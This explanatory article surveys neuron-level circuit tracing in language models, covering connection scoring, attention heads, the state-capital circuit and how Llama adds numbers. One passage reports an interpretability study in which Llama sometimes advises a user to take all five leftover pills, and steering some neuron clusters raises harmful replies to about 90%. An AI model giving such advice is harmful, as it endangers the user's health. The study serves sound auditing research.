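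Another option is to train models with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits were easier to understand, but the models were less capable. According to Turner and colleagues, a replication by Drori found that such circuits can be small and easy to interpret without being faithful to the model's computation. Training with fewer connections also doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

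### Whether layers share the same coordinates

Virtual weights would also be a poor guide if different layers represented the same thing differently. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 writes to a direction that means "plural", and a layer between 5 and 20 reads that direction and writes "plural" to a new one, which a neuron in layer 20 reads. The virtual weight between the two neurons might then be close to zero, even though the layer-20 neuron depends on information from the layer-5 neuron.

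Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers use different coordinates by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If the layers used different coordinates, a vector that meant "plural" in layer 5 should mean something else, or nothing, when added at layer 20.

This should make connections much easier to read, because a researcher could compare neurons in any two layers directly instead of translating between the layers' coordinates. A description of what a neuron writes would also apply to most of the later neurons that read it. If the neuron writes "Texas", searching for later neurons whose gate or up vectors match that direction should find plausible next steps in a circuit.

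The finding doesn't solve interference, because vectors in shared coordinates still overlap. It also concerns what neurons write, so it doesn't establish which later neurons use their output. If an attention head copies a neuron's output to another position, the head's value and output matrices transform it, so its direction may change.

### Scoring the connections on a text

To avoid most of the unused weights, Arora and colleagues score connections on actual texts. They use RelP, as they do for neurons, but take the derivative of a later neuron's activation in place of the logit difference:

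$$\mathrm{RelP}_{s \to t}(x) = v_s(x)\,\frac{\partial v_t^{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v_s}$$

where $v_s(x)$ is the earlier neuron's activation on the text and "frozen" means that RelP holds the same parts of the calculation constant as before.

In the first row of the table, RelP divides B's activation of 5.72 into 2.86 for the gate sum and 2.86 for the up sum. A supplied the whole gate sum and half of the up sum, so it gets 2.86 + 1.43 = 4.29, or 75% of the activation. Ablating A would have put its share at 100%, since B doesn't fire without it. RelP assigns the other 25% to the rest of the stream, because B's activation also depended on the half of the up sum that it supplied.

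A strong connection to B is of little interest if B doesn't affect the answer. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply A's share of B's activation by B's own score for the behaviour, and call the result the attribution flow:

$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathrm{RelP}_{s \to t}(x)}{v_t(x)} \cdot \mathrm{RelP}_t(x)$$

If B added 0.8 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", the flow from A through B would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Dividing by $v_t$ also keeps the sign of B's activation from distorting the result, since a neuron can help produce an answer by firing negatively.

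A may also affect B through a third neuron. The total effect of A on B includes such routes, while the direct effect leaves out any that pass through MLP neurons in between. The researchers get the direct effect by blocking the gradient at the intermediate MLP layers.

The difference between direct and total effects is important for drawing a circuit. In a chain of ten neurons where each directly affects only the next, direct effects give nine connections, which is the correct picture. Total effects give 45, because every neuron affects all those after it, and the drawing would no longer show the order of the steps. Total effects are more useful for predicting how ablating A will affect B.

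### How many connections a circuit needs

Arora and colleagues tested these scores on the subject-verb agreement sentences. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which form up to about 500,000 pairs on each example, and kept the pairs with the largest flows. They also removed any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing connections. Direct RelP scores did better than both total scores and a version of integrated gradients, and reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections.

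The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20% of 500,000, so one of the figures must be imprecise. If the percentage is correct, the circuit had about 50,000 connections. The discrepancy matters little, because even 50,000 connections would give each of the 1,000 neurons an average of 50 incoming connections.

That is a lot compared with the earlier result, in which about 200 neurons, with at most 19,900 connections among them, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Choosing neurons first and keeping every connection between them would therefore give a smaller and more faithful circuit than choosing the connections with the largest flows. The comparison isn't exact, because the 200 neurons were chosen using scores based on paired sentences, while Arora and colleagues give their connection formulas in the noisier form without pairs. Still, the result suggests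 removing weak connections hasn't yet made circuits much simpler.

It is also unclear how directly the test measures connections. Arora and colleagues' ablation formula replaces the activations of neurons and doesn't block signals between particular pairs. If they used it unchanged here, any connection they "removed" between two surviving neurons kept working. In that case, 80% faithfulness would show that selecting by score kept enough of the right neurons, but not that the 100,000 connections could achieve that faithfulness by themselves.

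Connections take more work than neurons both to score and to interpret. Scoring the neurons takes one backward pass, but scoring the connections takes another pass for each receiving neuron, or up to 1,000 per sentence. This is feasible for a few hundred sentences, although Arora and colleagues note that their code runs the passes one at a time, leaving much of the GPU idle. Interpreting the results is the larger problem. At a made-up price of ten cents each, having an agent study 1,000 neurons would cost $100, but studying 100,000 connections would cost $10,000 for a single grammatical rule.

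### What attention adds

Connections between neurons at different positions also depend on attention. In the form given in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), a head at position $t$ computes

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j)}, \qquad y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V\, x_i$$

The exponent is the attention score, and $a_{t,i}$ is the attention pattern. An output matrix $W_O$ then converts $y_t$ into what the head adds to the stream.

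It is fairly easy to calculate what passes along a connection through one head once the attention pattern is known. For an earlier neuron $s$ at position $i$, the contribution to the gate sum of a later neuron $t$ at the head's position is the product of three numbers:

$$a_{t,i} \;\times\; v_s \;\times\; \big(w_{\text{gate}}^{\,t} \cdot W_O W_V\, w_{\text{out}}^{\,s}\big)$$

The last is a virtual weight through the head and is the same on every text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a similar product to trace transcoder units back to earlier tokens.

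Like RelP, the attribution graphs that Anthropic draws with transcoders hold the attention weights $a_{t,i}$ constant. Both methods can therefore show that a neuron at the verb received its information from "secretary" in "The secretary near the cars", but not why the head attended to "secretary" rather than "cars". The head's choice is most of what one would want to explain in this sentence, because a head that attended to "cars" would have favoured "have".

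Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) admit in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this omission made Anthropic's graphs useless for many prompts. For example, when a prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly showed a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but explained almost nothing because it didn't show how the model found that word.

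A second difficulty, even with the pattern frozen, is that information can pass through several heads in succession, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two units. Llama has 32 heads in each layer. If a signal can skip each layer's attention or go through any one of its heads, it has more than $10^{15}$ possible routes across ten layers, not counting the different positions it could pass through. A direct RelP score sums over all these routes, so it doesn't show which heads mattered.

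### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath and colleagues start from a convenient property of attention scores. If the stream at each position is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query's position and one from the key's:

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i = \sum_m \sum_n q_m^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, k_n$$

where the $q_m$ add up to $x_t$ and the $k_n$ add up to $x_i$. The parts in their study were learned features from SAEs trained on the residual stream, together with a constant and the SAE's error. Listing the largest terms shows which combinations of features made the head attend there. They call these terms QK attributions, after the query and key.

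They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection, to find the heads worth examining. They avoid the exponential number of routes by placing learned features at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. But this makes connections through the MLPs nonlinear, so the scores may apply only to the prompt being studied.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads seemed to combine a general search for names with a specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones failed. They needed fewer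 than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads.

Another example shows how misleading a graph can be without this information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the answer traced back to fairly similar features at "banana", with no obvious reason for the opposite results. The difference was in which heads carried the information. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer to "No".

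The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found that features for numbers five apart interacted with the "5" or the "6", and saw no clear sign that the model first calculated the answer and then compared it with 23. Tracing only neurons, with the attention frozen, would show what happened after the heads distinguished the sums but not how they did so.

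QK attributions explain scores better than they explain attention, because the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of other positions. Suppose a head gives "secretary" a score of 4 and "cars" a score of 2. If these were the only words, it would put 88% of its attention on "secretary". Raising the score of "cars" to 6 would cut that share to 12%, although the score of "secretary" hasn't changed. To explain the pattern, a researcher may therefore have to explain the scores of many positions where the head didn't attend. Kamath and colleagues can look these up by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

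Other researchers train or search for units suited to attention. The forum post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* trains two transcoders, one for queries and one for keys, that together reproduce the attention pattern. Reproducing the queries and keys would waste capacity, because much of their variation affects only scores too low to noticeably affect the pattern. A second step looks for the pairs of units that matter.

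In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space that queries and keys share into a few small readable parts, so a high score means the query and key line up in one of them. Researchers at Fudan University have included attention units in complete circuit graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate these graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

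None of these methods uses neurons as its units, although the formula for attention scores allows it. By the 17th layer of Llama, 229,376 neurons have added their outputs to the stream at each position, so a single score would have about 53 billion terms, one for each pair of neurons. With a hundred active learned features on each side, it would have 10,000. The stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads, which a researcher would have to trace back to neurons at other positions. And Llama rotates its queries and keys according to their positions in the text, so the weight between two neurons in a given head changes with the distance between their positions.

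### Some heads are easier to read than others

Even with a method for explaining single attention scores, a researcher tracing a circuit would still want a description of each head that holds on other texts, as neuron descriptions are supposed to. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku in detail in *HeadVis* and got very different results.

One attention head was easy to understand. At the end of a line of verse, it attends to the line break after an earlier line that ended with a similar sound, and copies it. From "gleam", for example, it attends to the line break after "dream". Another head, which earlier work had described as measuring the width of lines of text, has three unrelated functions. Besides line breaks, it connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Its QK attributions suggested that it connected the tokens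 of every year from 1000 to 1999, but in a test of each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

A third head seems to detect places that don't belong with others. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, with one city wrongly included, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. But many of the ordinary texts on which it was active didn't clearly fit this rule, and some weren't about places.

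In one of these texts, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for the other African countries was 0.27. A reader couldn't have found this explanation from the words alone, because the head was responding to the information the earlier head had copied to the "a".

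The last head helps to choose answers to multiple-choice questions, but it also works on dialogue and on texts that label the sentiment of sentences. Luger and colleagues think it may have a single general function, finding content that the model has already marked as relevant. They couldn't describe this function precisely enough to predict when the head should attend, so they couldn't test the idea across a large set of texts.

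## Grouping neurons into steps: state capitals and recalled facts

A circuit with hundreds of neurons explains little until someone sorts them into steps. Arora and colleagues tried this on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To reason its way to the answer, a model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. The question doesn't mention Texas, so neurons that represent it would be evidence of an intermediate step. Researchers at Anthropic had already found such a step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using cross-layer transcoders.

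### From 257 neurons to 23

The team used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and started its reply with "Answer:", so that the next token would begin the answer. They had no second question to compare with, so they used zero as the baseline for each neuron's activation. They then used RelP to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the sum of the model's five highest logits, and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of this sum.

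These percentages overlap because neurons in successive layers each get credit for passing on the same signal. Even if every neuron had only just passed, the 257 scores would add up to more than 128% of the sum.

The sum is also a less specific target than the logit difference in the agreement experiments. For this question, the five most likely tokens are "Austin", "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas". A neuron that raises all five logits equally gets a high score without favouring "Austin" over the other four. A neuron that adds 1 to the logit of "Austin" and subtracts 1 from that of "Texas" scores zero, although it helps the model choose the capital over the state.

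The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand, each in a different layer. They appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, and seemed to be always active. Leaving them out is reasonable in an account of what is specific to the Dallas question, but the model's answer may still depend on them. Comparing that question with one about another city would have removed these neurons automatically if they fire equally on both.

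The researchers then went through the automated descriptions of the 257 neurons, picked out 23 that seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted these into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

The descriptions let the researchers sort the neurons without studying each one's texts or running experiments on it. But the group names are often more specific than the descriptions. In the Dallas group, one neuron fires mainly on Houston and the other on various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons fires on words ending in "un". The researchers had to interpret these descriptions in light of the question, as they had with the neurons for plural subjects.

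Arora and colleagues also knew which groups to look for, because the six match the categories from the transcoder study. They find the match striking, since both the model and the units were different, but it would be more striking if they hadn't chosen the 23 neurons themselves. Their account leaves out the other 234 neurons, which make up 91% of the circuit. Some of these may carry out the same six steps, and others may do something nobody has described. Better descriptions, such as those that Tigges and colleagues had agents write for another model, might have made more of them usable. A fairer test of the match would be to give all 257 descriptions to people who didn't know the earlier result and ask them to group the neurons.

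### Steering the groups

To test each group, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all its neurons by the same number and looked at the model's new answer. Multiplying by 0 switches the neurons off, and multiplying by a negative number reverses what they normally add. The researchers selected one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group.

Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer when suppressed, in ways that fitted their names. When the Texas group was suppressed, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence for the hidden step, because the group contains only two neurons and the question doesn't mention Texas.

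However, the choice of multipliers makes the test lenient. A multiplier of −4 makes a neuron fire four times as strongly as usual and with the opposite sign, which may have its own meaning. An effect at this setting shows that the neurons can change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them. The researchers also didn't report how often the model still answers correctly when only the 23 neurons are working, so we don't know how much of the behaviour the six groups account for.

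The six neurons in the "state" group didn't change the top answer. The model may not need the word "state" here, since "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to suggest Austin. Or these neurons may have passed the threshold by raising several of the five logits together. In either case, the circuit diagram may be wrong about the neurons' importance even if the descriptions of when they fire are right.

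The researchers also tested a single neuron on all 50 questions of this kind in their dataset. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 has the highest score in the "say a capital" group and is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value. In most of the questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

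The state was therefore available to the model, and one neuron strongly influenced whether the model then output its capital. Because this neuron's output vector is fixed, it pushes in the same direction whether the answer is Austin or Sacramento, so other parts of the model must supply the name. The neuron may make capitals in general more likely, or help to open the gates of later neurons for particular cities.

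### Letting software choose the groups

A few months later, the team automated the grouping in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It traces circuits in much the same way but then clusters and describes every neuron in them, so nobody has to pick out the meaningful ones.

ADAG represents each neuron by a two-part attribution profile. The input part estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each prompt token, and the output part estimates how much the neuron contributes to the logit of each likely next token. ADAG uses these profiles instead of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly because the tokens that matter may be far from where the neuron fires. For randomly chosen neurons in Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. The profiles exclude the start-of-text marker, although it receives most of the attribution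 in later layers.

To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input parts, $a$, and of their output parts, $b$. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same pattern and −1 for opposite patterns. ADAG replaces negative values with zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. The harmonic mean is 0 for two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

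ADAG averages $S$ over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. People still have to choose the number of clusters, and they chose 64 for the state capitals.

With this setting, almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10–23% of pairs for simpler methods. The clusters were also fairly even in size. However, their silhouette score, which measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The clusters are therefore poorly separated, and some of their boundaries probably depend on the method and the number of clusters.

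The profiles can also make steps harder to find, because they describe a neuron only by its links to the words of the question and the candidate answers. A neuron that recognises Dallas and a later one that represents Texas can both trace back to "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so ADAG may group them together. This may be why it produced one cluster called "Dallas Texas" where people had drawn two groups. The cluster is a reasonable unit for steering, but it hides the interesting step, from Dallas to Texas.

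### Scoring the descriptions

For each cluster, ADAG writes one description of what drives it and another of what it promotes. It generates, scores and selects these descriptions much as Transluce did for single neurons, except that the simulator predicts attributions instead of activations. Another model then condenses the two descriptions into a short label.

For comparison, an expert described eight groups that people had made by hand for the Dallas question. On inputs, the automated descriptions scored 0.77 on average and the expert's 0.78. On outputs, the automated descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The comparison involved only one expert, and the automated descriptions had an advantage because they were the best of 20 attempts by the same measure. The automated descriptions did noticeably worse than the expert's on what drives the "say Austin" group, scoring 0.44 against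 0.67.

Choosing descriptions by their scores doesn't guarantee that they make sense. The input description of a North Carolina cluster begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader", and the one for the Dallas cluster lists "hard drinks" as an example of a location. Labels can also change between runs. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's tables and "state tokens" in another.

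### Switching clusters off

ADAG's main causal test is stricter than the earlier one because it only sets a cluster's activations to zero. The table shows the model's top answer to each of three questions with one cluster switched off at a time. Each row uses the same cluster for all three questions, except the second, which uses a different cluster for each. The last question is about a city in Georgia, and the correct answer is Atlanta.

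| Cluster set to zero | Austin question | Sacramento question | Atlanta question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
| The cluster for the city and its state | Austin, 52.7% | Sacramento, 89.1% | Georgia, 75.8% |
| "State name bias" | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6% |
| "Not[southern capitals]" | Austin, 98.4% | Not listed | Georgia, 72.3% |

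The first row is the most convincing. With its cluster switched off, the model named the state in all three cases, as it often did when the researchers changed neuron 8079. The Atlanta question also supports the label "state name bias". The model seems to get this question wrong by default, since it still answered "Georgia" after nearly every other ablation, but switching off the "state name bias" cluster made the correct answer the most likely one.

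The other rows are less consistent. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which fits the label. Switching off the corresponding cluster for Los Angeles and California had little effect, so the model must have had other ways to identify the state. Switching off the "not[southern capitals]" cluster should make southern capitals more likely. "Austin" did rise slightly, but "Atlanta" fell to 26.6%, while many of the other ablations left it at about a third.

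Most clusters had little effect on their own. For the Austin question, the paper lists the effects of switching off 25 clusters, and 22 of them changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. When Arora and colleagues steered the clusters for one addition problem, 18 + 24, no single cluster changed the model's top answer. A cluster can have little effect because it is unimportant or because other clusters do the same thing, and changing one cluster at a time doesn't show which.

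The team repeated the capitals experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger model, and found the circuit cleaner overall. Only two of the 16 clusters listed had a large effect: "Austin Dallas capital", as expected, and "Sacramento S-capitals". Without the second, the probability of "Austin" fell to 1%. The researchers describe it as a broad cluster for capitals, so its automated label had missed most of its role.

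They also applied ADAG to a case where nobody knew the circuit in advance. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and can't remember which of five leftover pills to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. They traced more than 150 variants of this prompt, grouped the neurons into 20 clusters, and generated 50 replies to the original prompt for each setting. Without steering, 28% of the replies were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons in a cluster called "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, although 21% of the replies were incoherent. When they instead doubled the activations of a cluster that responds to the word "ridiculous", 90% of the replies were harmful.

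This result is useful because it identifies a specific word in the prompt and specific neurons that the word affects. But the same table shows that labels can be misleading. An auditor who trusted the label "medication safety deflection" would have expected switching off that cluster to make harmful replies more common, but there were none.

Readable neurons contributed less to ADAG's successes than one might expect, because ADAG forms clusters from the profiles alone, without using descriptions of individual neurons. It would work the same way on learned features. The main advantage of neurons here is still that using them doesn't require training a substitute. Descriptions of individual neurons may be useful for checking a cluster's label, or for separating steps that ADAG merges.

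### Facts spread over many neurons

Recalled facts, such as the capital of Texas, were one of the field's main reasons for giving up on neurons. If a model stores a fact across many neurons, a circuit for it might be too diffuse to read. Shone and Dunlap tested this by changing neurons, for instance switching them off, to see what it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. They then used the J-lens to see which concepts the neurons involved add to the residual stream.

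Changes to many neurons were usually needed, so the older observation was right, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that models recall facts through several interpretable paths, and that facts are readable even though they are distributed.

A fact can survive the loss of any one neuron if many neurons each contribute a little to it. Suppose the correct answer leads the next best by 3 logits, and 50 neurons each add 0.1 to that lead. Switching off one neuron lowers the lead to 2.9, so the model still answers correctly. Switching off any 31 makes it answer wrongly, and there are about 30 trillion ways to choose 31 neurons out of 50. Real neurons contribute unequally and affect one another, but researchers still shouldn't treat the first set of neurons that breaks a fact as the circuit for it, because another set might have worked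 as well.

The Dallas results are consistent with this. Switching off the whole "Dallas Texas" cluster still left "Austin" as the most likely answer. In the earlier experiment, changing only two Texas neurons changed the answer, but the researchers could choose a multiplier as extreme as −4. Pushing a few neurons hard towards another state is easier than removing everything that points to Texas.

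If concepts are "distributed but readable", a written circuit could give each concept one entry listing the neurons that carry it and their combined effect. The circuit would show several such entries contributing to the answer in parallel. In the example above, one line for 50 neurons about Texas would be short enough to read, and it would imply that the model can lose any one of them and still answer. Readable neurons make this grouping possible, because without descriptions nobody could tell that the 50 belong together. The grouping works only if the neurons in an entry do the same thing.

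Being related to a fact is a loose standard for judging whether neurons explain how a model recalls it. Neurons for Dallas, Texas, capital cities and Austin are all related to the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but they play different roles in recalling it. Neurons that are active on a question about Texas will often be about Texas, whether or not they affect the answer. A stronger test would compare the neurons that matter for a fact with others that are equally active on the same prompt. If both sets are about equally related to the topic, knowing what the neurons mean does little to explain how the model recalls the fact.

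Different facts also share neurons. The circuit for either of the "John" neuron's two facts would include that neuron, and switching it off could affect both. Editing one fact therefore requires knowing which other facts use the same neurons, which a circuit traced on a single question doesn't show. Removing knowledge has also proved difficult in practice. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

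## How Llama adds numbers: overlapping neurons, several explanations

Addition is a stricter test of neuron circuits than recalling facts. Every sum has one right answer, researchers can run all the sums in a range, and they know several methods that a model might use. Llama must also produce the complete answer in one step, without writing down a carry, because its tokenizer treats each whole number up to 999 as a single token.

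Since 2024, three teams have explained how models of about this size add two numbers. All three found neurons with simple firing patterns and supported their explanations with interventions on the model, but they describe the algorithm differently. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 helps show where they differ.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1, and repeats its main experiments on Llama 3 70B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. It uses activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation on one sum with its activation on another and measures how the probabilities of the two answers change.

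Besides the MLPs, addition needed only six attention heads. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the second number, and a third copies the plus sign. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream at the equals sign could read the answer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) finds that for three-digit sums, the model hardly needs attention after about the same layer.

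The team then patched single neurons in the later layers. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. For each of these 3,200 neurons, they plotted the activation for every pair of numbers up to 300. Many plots showed a simple rule, which the team calls a heuristic. Some neurons fire when a number or the result falls within a range, some when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a fixed number, and some when it contains a certain digit.

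The team shows four addition neurons as examples. Only neuron 10226 in layer 16, which responds to small numbers, should fire on 36 + 59. The others respond to results of roughly 240 to 300, to results with a 6 in the tens place, and to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

No single rule has to identify 95, because each neuron raises the logits of all the answers that fit its rule. Two made-up rules are enough to show how the votes add up:

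| Possible answer | Vote from "between 90 and 100" | Vote from "ends in 5" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. When they switched off the neurons whose rules fit a particular sum, accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons with other rules.

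This is good evidence that the neurons matter for the sums their labels describe, but weaker evidence that the labels explain how the model gets the answer. The faithfulness measure divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, so it can be high even when the model's answer is wrong. If the correct answer, 95, has a logit of 19 and 85 has the highest logit, 20, faithfulness is 0.95 but the model answers 85.

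The labels also did badly at explaining errors. In a sample of 100 problems, those the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but their neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less. A list of which rules apply to a sum therefore leaves out how strongly each neuron fires and what it promotes, which also affect the answer.

### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they could approximate the residual stream at a number $a$ by

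$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, which it goes round once every $T$ steps. On the circle with period 10, all numbers ending in 6 share a point. The first term places numbers along a line, which turns the circles into a kind of helix.

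A model that represents numbers this way can add them by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm, and they had earlier found it in small transformers trained on remainders. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
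| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is close to 95 |

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in either the real activations for the right number or the fitted helix. At the best layer, the real activations raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. PCA, a standard statistical summary, raised it by 6.13 with the same number of components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work, so the formula can't fit just any data.

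They also looked at GPT-J's neurons, which are easier to analyse than Llama's because they aren't gated. About 1% of them (4,587) were enough to complete 80% of the sums when the rest were mean-ablated. They then replaced these neurons' summed inputs with waves based on the helix, which kept about 75% of that performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 mostly read the two original numbers, and later ones mostly read the answer.

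The helix helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes too. When the model gives a wrong number, it is ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. Suppose each possible answer $c$ gets a score for how well it matches 95 on the four circles, with equal weights:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi(c - 95)}{T}$$

The correct answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81 because they match 95 exactly on three of the circles. So a small error could easily change the answer by ten. Failing to carry would also make answers ten too low, but the researchers found that answers ten too low were no more common on sums that need a carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that tests for a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, also acknowledges that models may not have one.

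Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where GPT-J does the multiplication needed to turn one angle by another, as in the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. They also found that the helix for the answer explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they suspect that Llama's gated neurons allow a different method.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies the gated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, starting with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of 12 and could find the answer by moving six steps around it.

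The team found the sum with distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions in the residual stream whose contents, when copied from one prompt to another, change the answer as a hypothesis predicts. The sum appeared in the output of the layer-18 MLP. When the researchers copied it from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

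They then looked for neurons in this layer whose output vectors lie largely within the directions for the sum. With a threshold chosen by eye, they found 28 out of 14,336. Nearly all the neurons they found in the same way for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28. To test them, the team set either the 28 neurons or all the others in the layer to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 neurons off | The layer's other neurons off |
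| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to addition. The 86.4% accuracy is for the model with the other 31 MLP layers and all the attention heads still running, not for the 28 neurons alone. Most of the drop from 94.6% came from sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

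As the sum increases, each neuron's activation rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output vector lies in the directions for that period. Neuron 10297, for example, fires when an even and an odd number are added, giving an odd sum, as in 36 + 59. Neuron 1712 fires when two even numbers are added, giving an even sum. Their output vectors are almost the same within the directions for the sum, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative when it fires, so the two neurons push in opposite directions. Switching both off made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

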